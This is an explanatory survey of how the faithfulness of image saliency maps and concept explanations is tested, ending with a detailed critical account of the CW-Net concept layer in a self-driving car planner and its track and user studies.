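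After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map of one test picture still showed a recognisable bird, but the signs of its values had changed. The correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomisation fell to about zero when signs were included, but remained high when only the sizes of the values were compared. Software that displays only size would show values of 3, −2 and 1 the same way as −3, 2 and −1. A device that displays integrated gradients should therefore use different colours for positive and negative values.

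In a second check, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to classes. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that, for every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the checks prove. It used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the relevant object was known. Both plain gradients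 and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. The paper concludes that the outcome of the checks depends on the pictures and is no reason to prefer either method.

The two-object test compared networks with different tasks rather than maps for different classes within one network, so it does not show that guided backpropagation is suitable for class-specific maps.

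*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version that starts at the output. In the example network, one difficulty is that randomising only the class weights leaves all 576 channels unchanged. If most of them are active around the lesion, a random weighted sum may highlight the lesion too, so even a faithful method can produce maps with some similarity before and after randomisation. Conversely, a map of fresh random noise would pass the check perfectly.

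The check is most useful for finding methods that ignore part of the network. For instance, the activation map of Mundhenk and colleagues does not use the class weights, so randomising them would not change it.

### Planted features

Researchers can plant a feature that the network has to use, so that they know what a faithful map should highlight. Suppose a developer pastes a ruler onto every melanoma photograph in the training set and onto no others. If the trained network stops recognising melanomas when the ruler is missing, it must have relied on the ruler. A faithful map should then highlight the ruler in any photograph that contains one. If the ruler covers 7 of the 49 positions in the map, a uniform map would put 14% of its total value there, so a faithful map should put well over 14% there.

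Kim and colleagues used captions for tests of this kind, De Santis and colleagues used tags, and Achtibat and colleagues used black borders. It is essential to check the network's behaviour first. One network ignored its zebra tag, so without this check a correct explanation of that network would have looked wrong.

A ruler is also easier to locate than most real evidence. The developer trains a special network for the test, so the result is evidence about the method in general, not about its maps for the network on the device.

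### Stability

Stability tests compare the maps for nearly identical pictures. A map can be stable but uninformative, like the single-value heatmaps of Dehghani and colleagues. A faithful map can also be unstable, because it has to change whenever a tiny change to the picture changes which evidence the network uses.

Some methods can give different explanations for the same picture and network. RISE draws its masks at random, so *Beyond aggregate scores* compares maps from three independent sets of 2,048 masks for 64 pictures. Concept vectors vary with the comparison pictures. CAM has no random step, so repeated runs on the same picture give the same map.

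Retraining the network can also change its explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking decides which of any two features matters more.

For example, suppose the left and right borders of a lesion are always either both ragged or both smooth. One network uses only the left border, and an equally accurate one uses only the right. A faithful ranking puts a different border first for each network, so it is not stable across retraining. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong for at least one of them, unless it ranks the two borders equally, in which case it is incomplete.

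### Tests for concept explanations

For a set of concepts, completeness is the extent to which their scores alone can recover the network's output. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, credit the idea to Yeh and colleagues. A simple measure trains a small classifier on the concept scores and compares its accuracy with the network's:

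$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{concepts}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{guessing}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{network}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{guessing}}}$$

If the network is right 80% of the time, guessing is right 20% of the time and the concept classifier is right 65% of the time, the completeness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A low value shows that the list of concepts is missing something, but a high value is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because concept scores can leak other information and enough random directions can recover the decisions of a linear layer.

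Grobrügge and colleagues instead base completeness on HU-MCD's division of the activations before a linear layer into concept parts $a_l$ and a remainder $a_\perp$:

$$w_c\cdot a = \sum_l w_c\cdot a_l + w_c\cdot a_\perp$$

In the earlier linear example, the "ragged border" direction contributes 5.8 of the picture's melanoma logit of 7, but it accounts for only a fifth of the squared length of the class weights. The rest of the weights could matter much more on other pictures, so a developer should check completeness for the class as well as for single pictures. In one example from the paper, the discovered concepts reach a completeness of 0.66 for a class.

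Concept deletion and insertion apply the pixel tests to whole concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues cut each picture into segments, assigned each segment to a concept, and removed or restored the concepts in order of importance. On 500 ImageNet pictures from ten classes, HU-MCD did better than ACE in both tests and at least about as well as MCD, which it extends. ACE's insertion result was close to random.

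Elisha and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. For ResNet-50, ConEx scored 51.2 for insertion and 8.7 for deletion, compared with 48.2 and 9.6 for MCD and 44.9 and 10.8 for ACE. Because both tests remove regions rather than individual properties, covering a ragged border also covers its colours. A large drop in the score therefore does not show whether the network used the border's shape or its colours.

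A causal test changes only the property in question and leaves the rest of the picture alone. For example, a developer could smooth the edge of a lesion without altering its colours and measure the change in the logit. If a concept explanation attributes 3.0 points to "ragged border" but smoothing the edge lowers the logit by only 1.0, the explanation probably includes the effect of something else. The test doesn't work if the edit changes other properties too. If an image generator adds a moustache along with a necktie, a developer can't tell how much of the change in the logit came from the necktie.

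FunnyBirds avoids this problem because software can redraw the same bird without its beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail, leaving no hole in the picture. The change in the network's output shows how important the missing part was. The results apply only to simple artificial birds and to a network trained to classify them.

### Recent comparisons

Elisha and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and six of them on 500 FunnyBirds pictures. The last column shows how well a map's ranking of the bird's parts matches the effect of removing each one, where 0.5 means no correlation.

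| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | FunnyBirds correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 | 0.64 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.0 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| Score-CAM | 56.9 | 12.0 | 0.57 |
| Ablation-CAM | 56.3 | 12.4 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 13.3 | 0.54 |
| FullGrad | 50.7 | 13.7 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 49.1 | 11.5 | not tested |
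| SHAP | 47.0 | 15.5 | not tested |

Iterated integrated attributions extends integrated gradients to the network's inner layers. Ablation-CAM weights each channel by how much the class score drops when that channel is removed. FullGrad combines gradients from every layer, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

A method's rank can depend heavily on the test. Integrated gradients had the third-best deletion score but the second-worst insertion score. The same test can also rank methods differently in different studies. Petsiuk and colleagues also used ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They found that RISE beat Grad-CAM on deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677), but Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on both in the newer comparison. Different network weights, pictures, fills or numbers of masks could explain the reversal. A developer should therefore compare methods on the network and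 pictures that the device will use, with identical settings.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Some methods come with mathematical guarantees instead of test scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, for example, are complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

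Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be a single black image or a collection of images. Both methods are also linear. If the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties do not help a user predict what happens when a feature changes. Three functions of a single input show why. Each goes from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the actual input $x = 2$, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for all three:

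| Function | Attribution at $x = 2$ | Output if $x$ rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | rises |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 1 | stays the same |
| $\min(2x,\, 3-x)$ | 1 | falls |

The second function is the earlier example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Its attribution of 1 correctly describes the change from the baseline but poorly predicts the effect of a small change to the current input.

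The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood where the user wants to predict the model's behaviour, which is normally true of a black image. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU neural networks satisfy this.

Suppose a user wants a rule that decides, from the attribution alone, whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of recognising a sensitive model, and its specificity is its lowest chance of recognising an insensitive one. For every possible rule,

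$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that recognises every sensitive model at least 90% of the time must therefore also wrongly label some insensitive model as sensitive at least 90% of the time. Randomly guessing "sensitive" 90% of the time does equally well. The same limit applies to deciding whether raising a feature's value increases or decreases the output.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed individual features of 20 test examples. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they do not show how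 well a heatmap identifies a whole region.

The impossibility has several exceptions:

- Gradients correctly predict the effect of a sufficiently small change.
- For a linear model, most attribution methods recover the effect of any change.
- A user who changes the feature and runs the model again observes the effect directly.

The exception for linear models applies to the part of the example network after the last feature map. That part contains only averaging and a linear layer, so CAM correctly predicts how the logit responds to changes in the feature map's activations. The exception does not apply to changes in pixels, because the layers before the feature map are non-linear.

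Running the model repeatedly can be slow. If the output cannot change too quickly, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That would take nearly seven minutes on the phone and almost an hour and a half on the 216 MHz microcontroller. Testing whether one particular edit changes the diagnosis takes only one extra forward pass.

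### Whether explanations help people predict a network

An explanation can be faithful without helping people predict what the network will do. The most direct way to test whether it helps is to show people some pictures with the network's outputs and explanations, and then ask them to predict its outputs for new pictures. A control group sees the same pictures and outputs without explanations. The new pictures should include some that the network gets wrong, because otherwise people can do well by naming the correct class.

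The experiments with people described earlier came close to this, with mixed results. People shown saliency maps could not reliably tell whether a network relied on the captions, but concept relevance propagation and Grad-CAM helped them recognise the influence of the black borders. CRAFT helped in two of three scenarios.

Larger effects appear in studies that ask people to match concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants a picture with one highlighted region and asked which of five groups of example segments it belonged to. Participants chose correctly 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9% with ACE and 31.2% with MCD. They recognised 67.1% of HU-MCD's concepts, 45.7% of ACE's and 50.3% of MCD's, though the difference in recognition between ACE and MCD was not statistically significant.

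Elisha and colleagues used nearly the same procedure with 58 participants, who were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. ACE's result was almost 16 percentage points higher than in the other study, so the scores depend noticeably on the participants and examples. Grobrügge and colleagues had excluded people who scored below 20%, which could raise the averages.

Both studies show that some methods produce more recognisable groups of segments than others. Participants did not have to predict the network's output in either study. Someone could match every wheel to the group of wheels without knowing whether the network uses wheels to recognise a car.

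A prediction study also needs enough answers to detect an effect. Suppose people predict a network's output correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance threshold takes about 350 independent answers in each group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so a study that collects several from each person would need more.

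### Whether faster, coarser maps score worse

The available results do not show that a map has to be slow to be faithful. RISE needed 8,000 forward passes per picture to beat Grad-CAM in one of the two comparisons above, and it lost in the other. In Krebs and colleagues' ROAD test, CAM beat occlusion, which is much slower. In the CIFAR-10 comparison from *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Grad-CAM was among the best methods under ROAR.

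But removal tests may favour coarse maps for the wrong reason. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph at random. After retraining, accuracy was 71.0% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle. Neither method used any information about a network, yet the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer much more of the missing content when the gaps are scattered.

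The same researchers then blurred the heatmaps from several methods. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A filter that spreads each high value to its neighbours had nearly the same effect. Only Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern, probably because its maps were already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where the maps from its own, more detailed method performed as well as Grad-CAM's once they were smoothed.

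Song and colleagues also give a simple example in which a useless map can outscore a faithful one. Suppose a picture has two independent pixels and the first alone determines the correct label. A faithful map highlights whichever pixel the network uses, even if the network mistakenly uses the second. A map that always highlights the first pixel gives no information about the network, but it gets the best possible ROAR score because removing that pixel removes all information about the label.

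FunnyBirds should be less sensitive to this bias because it compares the importance of whole parts and leaves no holes in the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on it and RISE scored 0.54, so RISE's extra passes again did not help. But both scores are close to 0.5, which means no correlation, and a 7 × 7 grid may be too coarse to separate a bird's eyes from its beak.

Making a saliency map coarser can make it less faithful. On the skin-lesion classifier, shrinking CAM to 4 × 4 clearly lowered its fidelity score. Removal tests tend to reward coarse maps, so this loss is probably real.

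A developer choosing between a coarse map and a detailed one can blur both to the same resolution before running the removal test. A blurred random map and a fixed spot in the middle of the picture are useful controls. If CAM does no better than the fixed spot, its score probably reflects where photographers tend to place the lesion.

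## A concept layer running in a self-driving car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) installed a concept layer in the planner of a self-driving car and ran it on a test track. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is a concept bottleneck built from an already trained network. It makes the planner choose where to drive based on its scores for eight or ten named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The researchers work at MIT and at Motional, a robotaxi company, and published the results in *Nature* in September 2026.

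The car's perception software turns camera images and laser scans into a list of nearby vehicles and people, so CW-Net doesn't work on the images themselves. The planner uses this list to produce a trajectory, the path and speed that the car should follow for the next few seconds.

### The planner and its new final layers

The original planner chooses a trajectory in four steps:

1. A scene encoder summarises the scene as a list of numbers.
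2. A generator proposes 146 candidate trajectories. Fixed rules supply 143 of them, and the network used as the scene encoder supplies the other three.
3. A second encoder combines the scene summary with each candidate, giving an embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that describes candidate $i$ in this scene.
4. A reward layer $R$ turns each embedding into one number, which estimates how closely the candidate resembles human driving. The candidate with the highest reward wins.

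The design builds on a planner from *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) that drove a car through heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's apparent preferences from their behaviour, so nobody has to write the reward by hand. CW-Net's planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving.

CW-Net removes the reward layer and puts two small networks in its place. A concept classifier $C$ gives each candidate a logit for every concept, and a new reward layer $R'$ computes the reward from those logits alone:

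$$\text{original: } r_i = R(e_i), \qquad \text{CW-Net: } r'_i = R'\big(C(e_i)\big)$$

The generator and both encoders stay frozen, so training changes only $C$ and $R'$. It minimises the average of two losses:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{trajectory}})$$

The concept loss penalises scores that disagree with the concept labels. The trajectory loss penalises the network for giving a low probability to the candidate the original planner chose. CW-Net therefore learns to imitate the original planner, including its mistakes, and does not learn directly from the human drivers.

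The researchers trained versions of CW-Net on two collections of labelled driving scenarios:

| Scenarios | Concepts | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | left, right, straight, stop, slow, approaching stopped vehicle, intersection, close to another vehicle | parked cars, traffic cone |
| 3,000,000 | slow, stop, fast, stop sign, traffic light, intersection, pedestrian, following, cyclist, pick-up and drop-off zone | cyclist, pedestrians |

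With 146 candidates per scenario, the two collections supply 73 million and 438 million training examples.

### Driving and concept accuracy

Kenny and colleagues compared the two planners in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The planners' results differed by less than 1% on every measure, so the concept layer did not make the driving noticeably worse. The original planner had weaknesses that CW-Net could copy. It avoided collisions in more than 90% of simulations when following a lane or slowing from high speed, but in only 81% when starting from a stop. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) describes the original planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

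Two planners with similar averages can still choose different trajectories in some scenes. CW-Net's scores explain the new planner's decisions, and they explain the original planner's decisions only as far as the two agree.

The concept scores were much less accurate than the driving. On scenarios held back from training, the averages over the concepts were:

| Measure | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
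| Accuracy | share of all answers that are correct | 0.54 |
| Precision | share of "present" answers that are correct | 0.23 |
| Recall | share of real cases that the classifier finds | 0.77 |
| F1 | combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best value | 0.31 |

A precision of 0.23 means that about three in four reports of a concept were false alarms. The average doesn't show how much the concepts differed. "Slow" had an F1 of 0.82, while "cyclist" had one close to zero. "Close to another vehicle" and "pedestrian" had relatively high recall but poor precision, so the concept layer often gave them high scores in scenes without a nearby vehicle or pedestrian.

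### Three surprises on a test track

During the track tests, a safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over if the car did something dangerous, and a support engineer and a researcher rode along. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the chosen trajectory and the concept scores as percentages. The researchers did not plan the surprising events. When one occurred, they recorded what the driver thought had caused it, both before and after the driver considered the scores.

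The car repeatedly stopped just before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", defined in the training labels as within 3 metres. After the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the score fell and the car drove off.

This is evidence that the parked vehicles were the cause, although moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone. Removing the vehicles without moving the car would have separated the two possible causes. The score could not have confirmed the driver's first guess, because the version of CW-Net tested had no concept for a pick-up zone.

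At another place, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The score for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The driver blamed the cone, but when the team removed it, the car stopped at the same place again, with a similar rise in the score.

The cone was therefore not needed for the stop. The test is weaker evidence that the score caused the stop, because the team changed the scene, not the score. Whatever made the planner brake could also have raised the score. Across the track recordings, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 0.5, but that correlation would appear whether or not the score caused the braking.

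The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so its behaviour gave the driver no reason to worry. But the concept layer's "cyclist" score stayed below 1% throughout. The driver eventually noticed the low score and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

The caution was justified, because a later analysis found that the perception software had detected the cyclist but the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as input. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had stopped the car each time.

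This is the most useful of the three episodes, because the score indicated a problem that was not visible in the car's behaviour. However, the engineers could not identify the fault from the score alone. The percentage would have been just as low if the planner had received data on cyclists but the classifier had rarely recognised them, so the engineers had to inspect the planner's inputs.

### Replaying the track episodes to other people

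The track tests involved few people, so Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three episodes to 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants first watched each video without concept scores, chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched it with the scores and answered again.

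Understanding improved for 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others. The researchers counted understanding as improved if a person switched from the wrong reason to the right one, became more confident in the right reason, or became less confident in the wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions.

No control group watched the videos twice without the scores, so some of the change may come from seeing the question again. The task also gave strong hints. A participant choosing between a traffic cone and an imagined stopped vehicle could pick the right answer from a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" without understanding the planner.

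### The study with recordings from public roads

A second study had a control group and more varied scenes, which the researchers recorded on public roads in Las Vegas. The planner was too experimental to drive there safely, so the safety driver drove manually for several hours while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers then selected moments when the driver happened to behave as the planner had in the surprising track episodes, such as stopping unnecessarily. No cyclists appeared in the recordings, so the researchers used scenes with pedestrians instead.

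The researchers recruited 100 people online and kept the 99 who passed attention checks. In the main comparison, 51 participants saw concept scores and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. Each person watched videos of six surprising and six ordinary scenes. After each video, the screen went blank and they answered six yes-or-no questions. Four tested perception (what the car's inputs were), one tested comprehension (why the car acted as it did) and one tested projection (what the car would do if something changed).

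The table gives the difference between the groups as Cohen's $d$, the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread between people. A positive value means the group with concept scores did better.

| Questions | Surprising scenes | 95% confidence interval | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.86 to 1.72 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | 0.58 to 1.41 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | 0.20 to 1.01 | −0.14 |

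All three gains in surprising scenes were statistically significant. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the concept group would score higher than a random person from the control group about 82% of the time on perception, 76% on comprehension and 67% on projection.

Projection improved least, although it matters most to a driver who may have to intervene. The large gain in perception is easier to achieve because displaying concept scores gives the driver more clues about what the planner detects than displaying speed and steering does.

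Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm in ordinary scenes, because none of those differences was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The comprehension result makes this less certain, since with groups of this size a $d$ of −0.51 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 before the correction. The concept scores may have made ordinary behaviour harder to understand, perhaps because frequent false alarms suggested causes that were not there. A larger study could settle whether they did.

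The recordings also limit the conclusion, because a person was driving in every video and participants were explaining and predicting the behaviour of a planner that did not control the car. The study shows that concept scores helped participants give the answers the researchers considered correct for that planner, but it does not measure whether the scores help drivers intervene sooner or have fewer accidents.

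It also does not test whether explanations must be faithful to help. An experiment could show one group the scores that determine the decision and another group equally plausible scores that do not. If both groups improved by the same amount, the benefit would come from the concept names rather than their role in the planner.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the concept scores are the only input to the final decision layer. In MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny says this design "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

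As with other concept bottlenecks, the guarantee is that the decision depends on the concept scores, not that each score measures the concept it is named after. The original planner ranked each candidate by a single number, which eight or ten logits can easily encode even if their names are wrong, so CW-Net's good driving isn't evidence that its concepts are accurate. The low precision suggests that many of the scores respond to something broader than the named concept.

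The training labels describe scenarios, such as one in which the car was near a pedestrian, so all 146 candidates in a scenario appear to share the same labels. If the scores matched those labels perfectly, every candidate would get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. Its choice therefore has to depend on differences between scores that should be equal under these labels.

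Suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead, and the reward is ten times the score for "approaching stopped vehicle". Braking scores 0.90, for a reward of 9.0, and driving on scores 0.85, for a reward of 8.5, so the car brakes. The vehicle is equally present for both candidate trajectories, so the 0.05 difference in score must come from the trajectories themselves. Braking may score higher because it resembles what cars do in scenes with a stopped vehicle. That would be a sensible basis for a decision, but the name on the dashboard describes the scene, not this resemblance.

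The real reward layer is non-linear, so the overall level of one score can also affect how the layer weighs differences in other scores. For example, a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" on every candidate could increase the reward for slow trajectories. The concept would then influence the decision, but the differences between candidates would still have to come from information that the labels do not supply.

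The dashboard shows only the winning candidate's scores, which indicate what the planner detected but not why this candidate beat the other 145. In the example, the driver would see 90% for "approaching stopped vehicle" even if every candidate had that score and something else determined the choice. Showing how much each concept contributed to the winner's lead over the best alternative would answer the driver's question more directly.

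Percentages can also hide differences that the reward layer uses. Logits of −5 and −10 correspond to probabilities of 0.7% and 0.005%, both of which look like zero to a driver. A "cyclist" score below 1% therefore does not prove that the unit had no influence.

### Decisions made outside the concept layer

In the episode with the parked cars, the scores had no influence on the decision. The team used an alternative design in which the original reward layer stays in place and the concept classifier reads the same embeddings alongside it, so deleting the classifier would not have changed the car's path. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this version may be less faithful. The episode shows that such scores can help a driver, but it is not evidence for causal faithfulness. Tomov's general description of the explanations as "directly determining driving behavior" does not apply to this episode.

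Even in the main design, the concept scores explain only the choice among the 146 candidate trajectories, not how the generator produced them. If all the candidates involve braking, the car brakes regardless of the concept scores. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar rule-based generator sometimes proposed only inappropriate trajectories.

Another program then changes the winning trajectory before the car follows it. On the track, the team used *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), a wrapper designed to turn a rough trajectory into one that a car can drive safely and comfortably. Depending on its settings, it also keeps the car away from other road users. In simulations with a different learned planner, making the car stay behind traffic crossing its path cut front collisions from 0.063 to 0.010 per scenario and the average distance driven from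 214 to 112 metres. The wrapper can therefore have a large effect on when a car slows down or stops.

The cyclist episode is an extreme case. The emergency system overrode the planner completely, so no concept score could have explained the stop. A dashboard could warn the driver by showing when the car departs from the planner's trajectory. Heim and colleagues suggest comparing the trajectories before and after their wrapper to find unsafe planning that the wrapper conceals.

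### Poorly separated concepts as a diagnosis

In response to the criticism that the concepts are inaccurate, Kenny and colleagues say they expect larger and better-trained planners to separate more concepts without special training. They also argue that a poorly separated concept can be informative. If the classifier cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, the planner may have been trained on too few traffic lights, which would explain why it fails to stop.

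The cyclist episode supports the second argument. The planner never received cyclists as input, the classifier could not detect them, and the driver was right to be careful. But a classifier may also score low when the embeddings do contain the concept, because it is too small or was trained on too few examples. Training a larger classifier on the same embeddings would help to show whether the concept is missing from them or the first classifier was too weak to extract it.

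It is harder to argue that a false alarm reveals a mistake by the planner. When "approaching stopped vehicle" rises on an empty road, the planner may have mistaken the scene for one with a stopped vehicle, as the researchers believe it did beside the cone. Or the score may be imprecise and rise in many scenes where the car drives on normally. If three in four alarms are false, one high score is weak evidence about the road, and a driver has to learn from experience which scores precede braking. A higher threshold can reduce false alarms. For the public-road recordings, the researchers counted "close to another vehicle" as active only when its score was above 0.94.

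They also report that the scores had much the same distribution on the test track and on public roads, more than a year apart and with different cars and software, and they interpret this as robustness. It could also be a sign that the scores are inaccurate. The car should come close to other vehicles at a different rate in Las Vegas traffic than on a private track, and an accurate score would normally reflect that difference.

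An experiment on recorded data could test the causal claim more directly. A developer could replay the approach to the traffic cone, lower the "approaching stopped vehicle" logit for all 146 candidates and see whether the planner still chose to brake. Repeating this with the other concepts would show whether this one affected braking more than the rest. To test whether the concept's name is accurate, the developer could add a stopped vehicle to otherwise identical scenes and check whether the score rose only when the vehicle was there.

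### Delay, hardware and the comparison with a microcontroller

MIT News describes the explanations as real-time, but neither the *Nature* paper nor the accounts from MIT and Motional name the car's computer or give the delay that CW-Net adds. The closest published timings come from Tomov and colleagues, who timed a planner of the same general design on hardware identical to the car's. It used a different scene encoder and had no concept layer. They combined it with the Lab2Car wrapper and with a simpler program that only smooths the trajectory:

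| Planner combined with | Median | Average | 99th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab2Car | 60 ms | 73 ms | 209 ms | 247 ms |
| Simple smoother | 14 ms | 15 ms | 21 ms | 26 ms |

Motional aims for its planners to produce at least ten trajectories a second, which leaves 100 ms for each. With Lab2Car, the planner typically met this deadline, but the slowest 1% of trajectories took more than twice as long. The same planner with the simple smoother never took more than 26 ms, so the network did not cause the delays.

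The concept layer should add little to this, because the encoders have already produced the embeddings. Its size is unpublished, but suppose each embedding has 256 numbers, the classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs, and the new reward layer has 64 hidden units. The two networks would then need 34,752 multiply-adds per candidate, or about 5.1 million for all 146. That is less than a tenth of the 56 million that MobileNetV3-Small needs for one picture.

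Even the 216 MHz microcontroller would finish in an estimated 23 ms at one multiply-add per clock cycle. The weights would take about 35 kB at 8 bits, and the 146 embeddings another 37 kB. Both would fit in the memory that Dehghani and colleagues left for explanations.

The rest of the car's software would not run on the microcontroller. That software processes camera and laser data 20 times a second, predicts the movements of other road users and encodes every candidate trajectory before the concept layer can run. A computer for this kind of work, such as the Jetson Thor, can have 250,000 times as much memory as the microcontroller and draws hundreds of times as much power. CW-Net's deployment therefore shows that a concept layer can run inside a working robot, but not that a microcontroller could run the planner that the layer explains.

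A person's reading speed may be a tighter limit than the computer's speed. People can't read each number on a display that changes ten times a second. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that, according to the researchers' project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. In the cyclist tests, the driver noticed the low score only over repeated runs. Noticing it then can change how someone supervises the car the next time, but it can't prevent a collision on the first approach.
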